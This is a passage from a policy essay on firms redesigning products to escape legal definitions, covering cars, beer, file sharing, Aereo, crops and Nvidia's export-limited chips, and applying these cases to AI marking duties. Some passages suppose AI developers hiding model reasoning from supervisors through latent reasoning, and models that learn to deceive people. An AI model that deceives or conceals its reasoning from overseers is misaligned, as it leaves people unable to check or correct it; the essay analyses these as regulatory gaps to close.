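The 200-token threshold allows an easier test. A researcher could ask a chatbot thousands of ordinary questions and count the tokens in each answer. If unusually many answers stopped just short of 200 tokens after August 2026, and the same company's earlier models showed no such cluster, the developer had probably adjusted the length of its answers to the rule. That would be a very small redesign, but it would show that developers respond to where the threshold is.

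Researchers could repeat the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who have published their detection tool, to see how many image generators now mark their pictures. A new sample of image generators would leave out companies that have stopped making pictures, so to find those, researchers would need to trace what happened to each of the original 50.

The most direct evidence would be an internal document that compares two designs and counts the cost of marking against one of them. The document would also have to show that the company would have chosen that design if not for this cost, since a product team might list a saving on compliance alongside a much larger saving on computing power.

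Nobody appears to have published any of these observations. It is also very early, because generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

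## Taxes and standards that reshaped cars and beer

Economists have had decades to collect the kind of evidence on cars and beer that is still missing for AI. Carmakers and brewers changed their products to qualify for a lower tax or an easier standard, and in some cases researchers can say how much they changed them.

### Bunching at a threshold

A notch is a point where a small change in a product causes a jump in its tax or legal burden. The American Gas Guzzler Tax has several. A manufacturer owes $1,000 on a new car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5, a difference no driver would notice.

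Fuel-economy labels create smaller notches because they round ratings to whole numbers. A rating of 29.5 appears as 30, while 29.4 appears as 29.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the lower tax or the better label. Economists call the resulting pattern bunching: many cars fall just on the favorable side of a threshold and few just on the other. If carmakers ignored the threshold, about as many cars would land just below it as just above, so bunching strongly suggests that they were aiming for it.

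The method doesn't require direct evidence of motive, such as an internal memo, so it suits the study of companies that prefer not to discuss their motives. However, bunching mostly catches small adjustments and can miss a complete redesign, because a car that clears the threshold by a wide margin might have done so anyway. Congress has not changed the steps of the Gas Guzzler Tax since 1991.

### Japan's heavier cars

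Japan's fuel-economy standards produced larger changes. They allow heavier cars to burn more fuel by lowering the target in steps as weight rises. Under the standard that applied to cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. Each company had to meet the average of the targets for the cars it sold, so adding a little weight to a model just below a step made it easier for the whole company to comply.

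In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) sorted the versions of every model on sale by weight into 10 kg groups. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the thresholds, to estimate how many versions would have had each weight if the thresholds didn't matter. At 1,520 kg the curve implies about 104 versions, but there were actually about 389, so about 285 were there because of the rule.

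Ito and Sallee assumed that those 285 came from the step just below, and adjusted the curve until the totals matched. On that assumption, the cars bunched at 1,520 kg had gained an average of 115 kg. Some carmakers may have jumped more than one step, in which case the true figure is higher.

The rule made about 10% of car versions on the market heavier, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight. The standards were meant to save fuel, but heavier cars use more of it.

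In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with different weight thresholds, and cars clustered at the new thresholds instead. This is strong evidence that the rule, rather than some engineering advantage, caused the earlier clustering at 1,520 kg.

Ito and Sallee also estimated the harm to other road users, since a heavier car does more damage to whatever it hits. They put it at about $2,000 per altered car, or $1 billion a year. The annual total assumes that the altered versions sell as well as the rest. They couldn't check this because their data count versions, not sales.

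The new standard replaced most of the old 250 kg steps with steps of about 120 kg. At most thresholds the estimated weight gain fell to between 50 and 70 kg, partly because the method limits each car to a jump of one step. Narrower steps also gave carmakers more thresholds to aim for. The United States chose a smooth slope for its size-based standards, which removes the steps but still rewards carmakers somewhat for building bigger cars.

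A threshold doesn't always have this effect. The US Clean Air Act exempts small firms in some polluted counties, and Ito and Sallee cite a study that found no evidence that firms changed their size to qualify. Firms did tend to locate in counties without the restrictions, which was apparently an easier way to avoid them.

### A car that counted as a truck

American fuel-economy rules treat cars and light trucks separately. In 2001 a company's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. A vehicle with mileage between those figures would lower the car average and raise the truck average, so its maker had good reason to want it classed as a truck.

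Yew and colleagues write that Chrysler chose the distance between the wheels of a 2001 model, evidently the PT Cruiser, so that it would count as a light truck. They say the company imported it as a passenger car to avoid a duty on trucks, then tore out the seats.

This mixes up two cases. Court records show that the one involving the seats concerned a Ford van. Chrysler built the PT Cruiser in Mexico, so it could enter the United States duty-free under the North American trade agreement, and customers got it with the back seats in place.

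The claim about light trucks is sound, although the distance between the wheels probably had little to do with the classification. Under the federal test at the time, a vehicle could count as a light truck if its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat cargo floor, as the PT Cruiser's could. From model year 2012, regulators stopped accepting removable seats as a qualification for vehicles with only two rows of seats.

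Without counts like Ito and Sallee's, it is difficult to say how much of the PT Cruiser's design was meant to satisfy the regulator, since many buyers also like a flat load floor.

### Ford's disposable seats

The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". The duty on a $20,000 van is therefore $5,000 or $500, depending on its classification.

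Ford began importing Transit Connect vans from Turkey in 2009, all with a second row of seats. According to the Federal Circuit's appeal judgment in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), workers converted the cargo version at the port after it cleared customs. They unbolted the rear seats, removed the seat belts, bolted a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. The customer received a two-seat van, and the removed seats were recycled or thrown away.

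The seats at first resembled those in the passenger version, but they got steadily worse. Ford took away the head restraints and the mechanism for folding the seat forward. It later removed four of the seven wires in the seat back, used a cheaper cover, and left the visible metal unpainted. Ford didn't test these changes on consumers, since no consumer was going to sit in the seats.

Customs officials decided in 2013 that Ford's vans were goods vehicles. The Court of International Trade disagreed in 2017. It judged the vans by their condition at the border and held that Ford had engaged in legitimate tariff engineering, the practice of designing a product to qualify for a lower duty. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision two years later, holding that the words "principally designed for" imply a use, so the lower court should have considered what Ford intended the vans for.

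The appeals judges accepted that the van's structural features favoured classing it as a passenger vehicle, according to Customs Law's blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019). But the van's intended use was decisive. The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal.

In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle customs claims over cargo vans. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) reports that about half was for lost duties and the rest for penalties. UPI (2024) reports that more than 160,000 Transit Connects were imported between April 2009 and August 2013, a total that may include passenger versions. The settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* notes that there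 was no finding of liability.

The company imagined earlier, which sends latent data to a phone that turns it into a picture, is a little like Ford. Its product has one form at the point where the company wants the law to apply and another when the customer uses it. A court that reasoned like the Federal Circuit would pay attention to the picture. European judges don't have to follow that reasoning, and the marking duty is worded differently.

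### Beer with less malt

In the early 1990s Japan taxed beer-like drinks by the share of malt in their ingredients. The tax on a 350 ml can was about 78 yen for drinks with at least 67% malt, 53 yen for those with between 25% and 67%, and 29 yen for those with less. These figures are converted from the per-kilolitre rates in *Miyakodayori 52*, published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

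In October 1994 Suntory launched a drink with 65% malt, two percentage points below the threshold for a higher tax. This saved about 24 yen a can. Sapporo followed with a drink below 25% malt, which saved about 49 yen. These low-malt drinks are called *happoshu* in Japanese.

In 1996, the government began taxing drinks with at least 50% malt as beer and raised the rate for those below 25%. Brewers concentrated on drinks below 25%. The government raised the tax on those again in 2003, and Sapporo developed a beer-like drink with no malt. Other brewers copied it, and the new class became known as third-segment beer.

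Japan's government eventually stopped moving the tax boundary between similar drinks and began to remove it, bringing the rates together in three stages. The Ministry of Finance explains that the tax gaps were affecting product development and sales.

| Tax per 350 ml can, in yen | Beer | Happoshu with under 25% malt | Third-segment beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | 77 | 46.99 | 28 |
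| From October 2020 | 70 | 46.99 | 37.8 |
| From October 2023 | 63.35 | 46.99 | 46.99 |
| From October 2026 | 54.25 | 54.25 | 54.25 |

The brewers then started turning their imitations back into beer. Vino Joy's *Japan is set to unify taxes for three different types of beer* (2026) reported in January that Suntory was reworking its best-selling Kinmugi to qualify as beer. By September, Asahi, Kirin and Sapporo were doing the same with well-known third-segment brands, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Beer makers prep for battle as Japan unifies liquor taxes* (2026).

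Early sales figures suggest a large shift toward beer. In October 2026, the four big brewers' beer sales were 22% higher than a year earlier, while happoshu sales fell 36% and sales of third-segment drinks fell 85%, according to *Tax Cut Boosts Beer Sales in Japan by 20 Pct in Oct* (2026).

Much of this increase is probably relabelling. Vinetur's *Las ventas de cerveza suben un 22% en Japón tras la reforma* (2026) points out that part of it comes from drinks that used to be counted in other categories. Sales of established brands are consistent with this. Kirin's Ichiban Shibori grew 8% and Sapporo's Black Label 3%, while Suntory's Premium Malt's and Asahi's Super Dry both fell, though Super Dry had sold unusually well in the same month a year earlier. Shoppers may also have stocked up on the cheaper drinks in September.

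The relabelling is the more interesting result on whether law shapes products. Once the tax advantage disappeared, brewers no longer had a reason to keep these drinks out of the beer category, and they changed the drinks within months. The equivalent for AI would be if a country repealed its marking duty and written answers then returned to products that had dropped them.

Canned cocktails and similar fizzy drinks are still taxed about 19 yen less than beer, at 35 yen. A brewer could try to make a beer-like drink that falls into that class, though removing a little malt would presumably not be enough.

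### What AI developers would gain

With bunching, disposable seats and low-malt beer, the law drew a sharp line, crossing it saved a lot of money, the change cost little, and buyers either didn't notice or didn't much mind. Beer drinkers probably did notice, but they cared enough about price to accept less malt. *Beer and Low Malt Beer Taxation and Welfare in Japan* (Keida, 2012) estimated a price elasticity of about 4.3, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 4.3%.

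AI output rules often have the sharp line, as in the EU's closed list of content types, but a developer can't approach it gradually. A carmaker can add ten kilograms and a brewer can take out two points of malt, but output either is text or isn't. Replacing text with actions is a bigger step, and it leaves nothing for a bunching study to count. The exception is the marking code's 200-token threshold, for which the test suggested earlier would be a bunching study.

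The comparison is weakest on savings. Ford saved money on every van and Suntory on every can, so the redesigns were worth more as sales grew. Most of the cost of marking, however, is fixed, so the subscription manager described earlier would pay roughly the same for legal advice and paperwork with 1,000 clients as with 10,000. The biggest developers therefore have the least to gain per customer from avoiding the duty, whereas Japan's biggest brewers had the most to gain overall.

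The cost of losing customers who dislike watermarks does grow with sales. Developers may also have to repeat the heavier duties on general-purpose models for each new model, so the maker of a robot model that produces no words and was exempt from them would be in a position more like Ford's.

The last two conditions, a cheap change and a buyer who hardly notices, hold for a new browser agent but not for a chatbot or a video generator. For agents, then, the incentive is weak mainly because the saving is small. If lawmakers attached expensive duties to written output, agent developers would have an incentive much like the one that led brewers to make low-malt beer.

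The cases also suggest how long a correction can take. Thirty-two years passed between Suntory's first low-malt drink and the single tax rate. Ford had been importing its vans for nearly three years before the Port of Baltimore told it about an investigation, and the appeals court ruled against it seven years after that. The European Commission can move faster, because it can revise its guidelines without new legislation. But an official who suspected an AI developer of dropping written output to avoid a rule would have much less evidence than the customs officers, who could inspect a van and find the seats at the port.

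## File sharing, crops and chips redesigned around a legal definition

Some companies have gone further than adjusting a car's weight or a beer's malt. They rebuilt a product without the feature the law depended on, and it still did much the same job. The clearest examples come from copyright law. Writers on avoision also cite crops, though the evidence there is weaker. American limits on chip exports prompted a redesign within weeks.

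### Napster's index

Napster, a music-sharing program from 1999, left all songs on its users' computers. Each computer sent a list of its songs to Napster's servers, which kept an index that anyone could search, and users copied songs directly from one another. In February 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against Napster, largely because a company that runs an index can find out which songs people are copying and block them.

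Napster's successors removed the central index. The Supreme Court's 2005 opinion in *MGM v. Grokster* describes two of them. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, used a network called Gnutella. In some versions, a user's computer sent a search to the computers connected to it, which passed it on to others. Grokster's program had some users' computers keep temporary indexes of the files on the computers connected to them. No searches went through either company's servers, so the companies didn't know who was copying what.

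This worked in the lower courts. A district court in 2003 and an appeals court in 2004 found that the companies lacked knowledge of specific infringements and couldn't supervise their users. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, this was the first music file-sharing case in which a court shielded the software companies. The copyright owners' statistician had found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted works, a figure the companies disputed.

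In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The ruling didn't forbid networks without a central index, but the companies had left plenty of evidence that they aimed to promote infringement. A StreamCast executive wrote about capturing 32 million Napster users if a court shut Napster down, and a proposed advertisement included the line "What will you do to get around it?"

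### What the Napster ruling caused

In *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, a law course page, Seltzer recounts that programmers quickly built decentralised networks after the court order against Napster. She asks students whether this was wrongful inducement or sensible risk management. One such network, Gnutella, came out before the order, in March 2000, though after the record companies had sued Napster.

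Decentralised networks also have ordinary advantages. The Supreme Court noted that they save the cost of a server, can deliver popular files faster, and keep working if one machine fails. Universities and government agencies use them for those reasons. Latent reasoning raises the same difficulty, because a design that escapes scrutiny is also efficient.

StreamCast's documents prove that it wanted Napster's users, but not that it chose its design because of the Napster case. Grokster licensed its network from another developer rather than designing it. StreamCast's response to monitoring is better evidence of motive. It turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. A company that had dropped the index only to save money on servers would have had little reason to do either.

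The law strongly affected which design succeeded, though it probably didn't cause the invention. Napster's users were looking for a replacement, and any replacement with a central index would have faced the same lawsuit. This is the avoidance by software design that Wu described.

StreamCast's loss in court did not end the technique. In 2018 music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing songs over BitTorrent, another peer-to-peer system. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), this kind of liability now requires a company to induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it, and knowing that some customers infringe isn't enough. A developer who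 built something like Morpheus today and wrote no e-mails about Napster's users would be harder to sue than StreamCast was.

### Aereo's antennas

Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee, but it had no licence from the programmes' owners. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) described its equipment as servers, transcoders and thousands of dime-sized antennas, all in a central warehouse.

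One large antenna could have supplied all of Aereo's viewers, but the company used many small ones because of how American copyright law treats public performance. Under that law, a company needs permission to perform a work publicly, which includes transmitting it to the public. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that a cable company wasn't performing publicly when it played each customer a recording made for that customer alone. Aereo applied the same idea to live television. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned them an antenna, made a separate copy and streamed it to them. Aereo could then argue that it was making thousands of private transmissions rather than a public one.

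JD Supra's *Cheap Internet TV Thwarted* reports that Aereo had consistently won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2014, about two years and three months after its launch in New York. The majority thought Aereo was too much like the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. A note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*, interprets the decision as a refusal to let new architecture get around the language of the Copyright Act.

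The law plainly shaped the design here. People would have wanted cheap internet television under any copyright law, but nobody would have bought thousands of antennas to provide it without a legal reason. Without the 2008 ruling, the company would probably have had to pay for licences or stay out of the business.

Courts won't necessarily see through such designs. As Esquenet and Westley (2014) point out in *Television Broadcasters Prevail in Dispute Over Disruptive Content Distribution Technology*, the Court kept its ruling narrow and said it didn't expect to discourage new kinds of technology. It also had an unusually good comparison, because Congress had rewritten the law in 1976 to cover cable systems, and Aereo looked like one to its customers. A judge considering an AI agent that replaced a chatbot would have no equivalent statute to draw on.

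### Crops made with radiation and chemicals

In the earlier plant-breeding example, Yew and colleagues write that seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. This account is mostly true, but it wrongly suggests that the rules started the practice.

In mutagenesis, a breeder exposes seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations, grows the survivors, and keeps the few plants with a useful new trait. Genetic modification in the everyday sense usually means transgenesis, in which a laboratory inserts a gene from another organism. The EU's first directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, in 1990, and its 2001 replacement both exempted plants made by mutagenesis. A company that wanted a crop to survive a weedkiller could therefore get the trait by mutagenesis and avoid the approval process.

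But breeders had been using radiation since the late 1920s, about sixty years before the first directive. They used gamma rays to create Golden Promise, a barley long popular with British brewers and whisky distillers, which went on sale in the 1960s. Lawmakers exempted the technique because it was already common. The rules can't have caused its invention, though they may have kept it in use for longer by making transgenesis expensive. Yew and colleagues don't give the figures needed to test that, which would compare how often breeders used mutagenesis before and after 1990, in Europe and in countries with lighter rules.

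They also describe the resulting crops as technically not genetically modified, which EU law no longer supports. A French farmers' union, worried about weedkiller-resistant crops, challenged France's exemption for mutagenesis, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice. In July 2018 the court ruled that plants made by mutagenesis are genetically modified organisms. The directive's duties apply to plants made by newer methods, but not to those made by methods with a long record of safe use.

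The court's ruling covered gene editing, which can make a precise change at a chosen place in a plant's DNA. CRISPR, the best-known method, dates from 2012. A breeder could irradiate thousands of seeds, cause many unknown mutations in each, and sell a resulting plant without approval under the directive. A plant made by using CRISPR to introduce just one of those mutations needed approval. The ruling closed a new way around the directive, but it also made a plant's legal treatment depend on the age of the technique used.

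Lawmakers have since changed course. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, describe Regulation 2026/1388, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026. It creates two categories:

- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number and type of changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants.
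- **NGT-2** plants have more extensive or complex changes. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), they stay under the existing rules on genetically modified organisms.

The European Parliament's announcement, reposted by Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics rather than by how breeders made them. The new rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so gene-edited plants remain under the old ones until 2028.

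A rule about the result can still encourage redesign. A plant with one change too many for the first category (NGT-1) would need a full risk assessment, so its breeder would have a reason to leave that change out. Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't qualify for NGT-1, however small the change. A company that wants a weedkiller-tolerant crop therefore still has a legal reason to prefer radiation, the technique supposedly used to exploit the original gap.

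The old rules may also have led breeders to go where approval was easier, much as some American firms moved to counties with lighter pollution rules. Parliament mentions gene-edited products already on the market or in advanced development outside the EU, such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes.

### Chips with slower links

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as the reasons. Exporters needed a licence, and BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

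The rule combined two measurements. The first was processing performance, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 (312 × 16). The second was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second, which was exactly the A100's speed.

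The speed of this link matters for training because developers split a large model over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both limits. Nvidia left the A100's processor at 4,992, cut its link to 400 gigabytes a second, and called it the A800. It announced the chip in November, about a month after the rule. The H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023.

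The slower links between chips reduced performance, but customers could partly make up for this with software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers adapted the training program to the slower links.

Even without a bunching study, there is little doubt that Nvidia made the A800 because of the export limit. Nobody wanted a slower link for its own sake, and Nvidia kept selling the faster version elsewhere. Nobody has yet made this kind of comparison between countries for AI output. It is less clear whether the A800 was avoision, because Nvidia sold a weaker product that fell below BIS's limit, which is partly what an export limit is for. Still, the limit didn't achieve what BIS wanted. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS later said that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with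 military applications".

BIS announced new limits in October 2023, eleven months after the A800. According to its press release, it dropped the limit on link speed, kept the one on processing, and added one on performance density. Density is the processing score divided by the chip's area, so a company can't lower it by splitting a restricted chip into several small ones. The A100 scores 4,992 and measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Half of an A100 would score only 2,496, well below the processing limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0. The new rule restricted chips with a density of at least 5.92 once their score reached 1,600, so both halves would need a licence.

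### Where the chip rules stand now

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing power but fast memory, which neither of the 2023 limits measured. The US government started requiring licences for it in April 2025 and reversed course that summer.

The policy loosened further in January 2026, when BIS (2026) moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a processing score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the A800's score. JD Supra describes the change as carrying out President Trump's decision to allow these sales in return for a 25% fee. A later government can evidently loosen a rule even after its gaps have been closed. Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling AI chips to China by November, according to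 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies could also get around the rules without a new chip, by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The restricted chips would never enter China. BIS put a rule covering this into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

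A data-centre company might respond by splitting 1,000 chips between two buildings, so the rule adds together sites that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also requires licences for sending these chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

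### How quickly the law responded

| New design or practice | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised music sharing, after the Napster appeal ruling of February 2001 | Supreme Court ruling, June 2005 | 4 years 4 months |
| Aereo's launch, March 2012 | Supreme Court ruling, June 2014 | 2 years 3 months |
| CRISPR, 2012 | EU court ruling, July 2018; new regulation, June 2026 | 6 years; 14 years |
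| A800, November 2022 | New BIS limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Renting chips abroad, which the October 2022 limits on shipments didn't clearly cover | BIS rule, November 2026 | 4 years 1 month |

BIS was fastest with the A800 because it can put a rule into force first and ask for comments afterwards. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it defends this by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. Speed had a drawback, though. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a few experts could fully understand it and that cautious firms would give up lawful sales. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway.

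A court can't act until somebody sues, and then the losing side appeals. Aereo and the file-sharing companies won in the lower courts, so for years anyone copying their designs had favorable rulings to rely on. Legislation took longest. The crop regulation passed after more than eight years of negotiation and political discussion, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

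The long delay over rented computing power suggests that BIS does not deserve all the credit for restricting the A800. The A800 was a named product from one American company, and BIS could set a numerical limit that covered it. Rented computing power involves foreign data centres, cloud companies and friendly governments. An AI developer that changed a chatbot into a product that takes actions would present a problem more like renting, because no single number separates the new product from the old.

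### The closest case for AI

Latent reasoning is most like decentralised file sharing. Napster's index helped users find songs, but it also gave outsiders a record of what people were copying. Its successors let users find songs without a central index, so that record disappeared. Similarly, a model that stopped writing out its reasoning would still answer questions, but its supervisors would lose one way of checking it. Both changes also have good engineering reasons, so it would be hard to prove that the law caused them.

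Aereo is a better analogy for the company that sends latent data to a phone, which turns it into a picture. Both companies changed how the product reached the customer without changing the customer's experience. The A800 is a poor analogy because nothing about the chip was hidden, and anyone could measure its slower link.

The comparison with file sharing fails because file-sharing companies had more to lose. American copyright owners can claim up to $150,000 for each work someone wilfully infringes, so a service responsible for sharing a thousand songs could owe $150 million. Napster couldn't comply cheaply and stay popular, since most of its users came for music they hadn't paid for, whereas a chatbot company can add a watermark and keep nearly all its customers.

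The file-sharing companies also gained legally from not knowing what their users did. Ignorance wouldn't help an AI provider avoid the EU's marking duty, which applies to generated text whether or not the provider has read it. California's SB 53 comes closer to rewarding ignorance, because its deadline for reporting a dangerous deception may never start if the developer can't read the model's reasoning. But unlike StreamCast, which had nothing to gain from learning about infringement, an AI developer badly needs to know if its model is deceiving it.

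Another difference is that StreamCast lost control of Morpheus once users downloaded it, because it ran on their computers. Most leading AI models run on their developers' servers, where the EU's AI Office can demand access. Models that anyone can download are more like Morpheus, since a developer can't add a record of the reasoning to copies it no longer controls.

Replacing text with actions is less like file sharing, because a browser agent's clicks reach a website that can log them, and a person who pays for a train ticket will notice if the agent books the wrong one. But a content rule gives developers a reason to switch to actions, since they would have less to mark, while switching to latent reasoning doesn't reduce what they have to mark.

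## Other ways to define scope and the distortions they bring

Lawmakers who worry that developers will design around an output list can widen the list or choose a different trigger, but each alternative gives developers something new to design around. Lawmakers also have no settled model to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules on frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, found broad agreement on duties such as assessing and reducing risks, but disagreement about what the rules should govern.

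### Adding a catch-all clause

The simplest change to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act would be to add "or similar material" to its list of audio, images, video and text. This would help cover new media formats, such as the handshake felt through a robotic glove, and pictures sent as latent data. It would do little to cover actions such as mouse clicks, which aren't much like the listed types. To cover some clicks, a drafter has to state what the listed types have in common, which is that people perceive them and may think a person made them.

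Paz wants officials to simulate how firms would respond to a rule before they adopt it. A cheap version is to run a few products through a draft on paper. In simplified form, the present clause says:

> Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in machine-readable form.

A redraft might say:

> The provider of an AI system must mark, in machine-readable form, anything the system generates or does that people are likely to perceive and could mistake for a person's work or conduct. This covers audio, images, video, text and similar material, as well as actions, even if other software processes the output first.

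| System | Present wording, as the Commission reads it | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Mark text, except very short outputs and code | Also mark a one-word product review |
| Video generator | Mark video; unclear if the provider sends only latent data | Mark video, including video sent as latent data |
| Browser agent | Mark e-mails but not clicks | Mark e-mails, likes, votes and star ratings, but not clicks that search a timetable |
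| Robot controller | No mark | No mark in a closed warehouse; possibly a mark in a driverless car |

The main gain is in handling an agent that likes one post from 5,000 accounts, because its provider would have to send the platform a signed note with each like.

But the redraft also covers harmless products. When a browser agent reserves a train seat, other passengers see that the seat is taken and assume a person chose it, so the reservation needs a mark. So does a home-security system that switches lamps on and off while the owners are on holiday. The system is meant to make burglars think someone is home, and a machine-readable notice that nobody is there would defeat its purpose.

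A drafter could limit the clause to actions that express an opinion to the public through an online account. That exempts the train seat, the lamps and the driverless car, but it also exempts an agent that plays a song 5,000 times to push it up a chart, because playing a song isn't obviously expressing an opinion.

Providers could also evade the redraft by having an agent line up fifty likes for its user to approve with one tap, then claiming that the user did the liking. The European Commission (2026) addressed a similar problem in its guidelines on Article 50(1), which exempt AI replies only if a person has properly reviewed and sent them. The redraft would need an equivalent sentence.

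### Borrowing from tax law

People have long rearranged their affairs to fit tax definitions, and many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule. The EU's 2016 directive on tax avoidance, for example, requires member states to ignore a company's arrangement if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality and one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law.

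An AI law could include a general test of purpose, under which a provider would keep any duty that it redesigned a product mainly to escape. Yew and colleagues propose a narrower change. They want EU lawmakers to clarify that wrapping an AI system in a human or software "veneer" doesn't take it outside the Act, which would close particular routes without testing the provider's purpose.

The general test would work on crude cases. A chatbot that splits each answer into 190-token messages to stay under the marking code's threshold has no good commercial reason to do so. But a company whose video generator sends latent data could cite the bandwidth saved, and a robot maker that drops its predicted video could cite speed. A new browser agent has no earlier version to compare it with. Nearly all the designs that most worry critics have a valid engineering reason, so the test would seldom apply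 to them.

Remedies are also harder. A tax office can recalculate a bill as if the arrangement had never happened, but a regulator can't mark sentences that a product never wrote, so it could only impose a fine or order a redesign.

If liability depended on motive, companies' lawyers would make sure that every design document mentioned speed, and the documents would become less useful as evidence. A cautious firm might also delay an honest improvement because it was ready a month after a new duty began.

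### What vagueness costs

Broad clauses make it harder for a company to know what the law requires. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours regulating frontier AI, complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). A developer in that position can't tell which tests to run or when it has done enough.

Uncertainty does stop companies from designing a product to fall just short of the rule's limit, because they can't tell exactly where it is. But it burdens small companies more. A leading developer can pay lawyers to argue about "similar material" for years, while the small company selling a subscription manager would probably mark everything or drop the feature. Judges may also hesitate to uphold a large fine when the wording gave little warning.

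For marking duties, a better compromise might be a precise list that the regulator can extend after giving notice. Developers could exploit a gap until the regulator acted, as Nvidia did for eleven months with the A800, but everyone could tell from the current list what the duties covered.

### Use and impact

Wang and colleagues prefer rules about uses and consequences because a general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or screen tenants, and the risks have little in common. A rule on the model itself has to cover all of these uses, so it leaves out most of the details that matter. A rule on tenant screening can address discrimination directly, and a developer can't escape it by having the model take actions instead of producing text.

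Whether each of the four example systems is in scope then depends on what it is used for. No special duties apply to a chatbot that recommends films until a landlord uses it to rank applicants. The rules cover the browser agent when it rejects a tenancy application but not when it books a train. Fraud law applies to whoever uses a video generator to impersonate a finance chief, and safety law applies to a robot working near people.

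Rules triggered by use give companies a reason to describe their products narrowly. Under the AI Act, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose can take over the provider's duties, so a provider benefits from not anticipating other uses. Yew and colleagues also report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Such policies could exclude a program that only ranks candidates, even if the recruiter always picks the top one.

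*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that use triggers can burden far more people than rules on developers. It cites HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill required a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The paper's example is a small business, which it acknowledges the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the problem.

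Their other objection is harder to answer. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect the deception and may be its victims. Wang and colleagues partly agree, since they accept technical triggers for catastrophic risks.

They also suggest controls on things other than AI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as information, so governments can screen sales of the materials and license the researchers. These controls work the same way however an AI system delivers its help, but they would weaken if AI found a recipe that used uncontrolled ingredients.

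### Training compute

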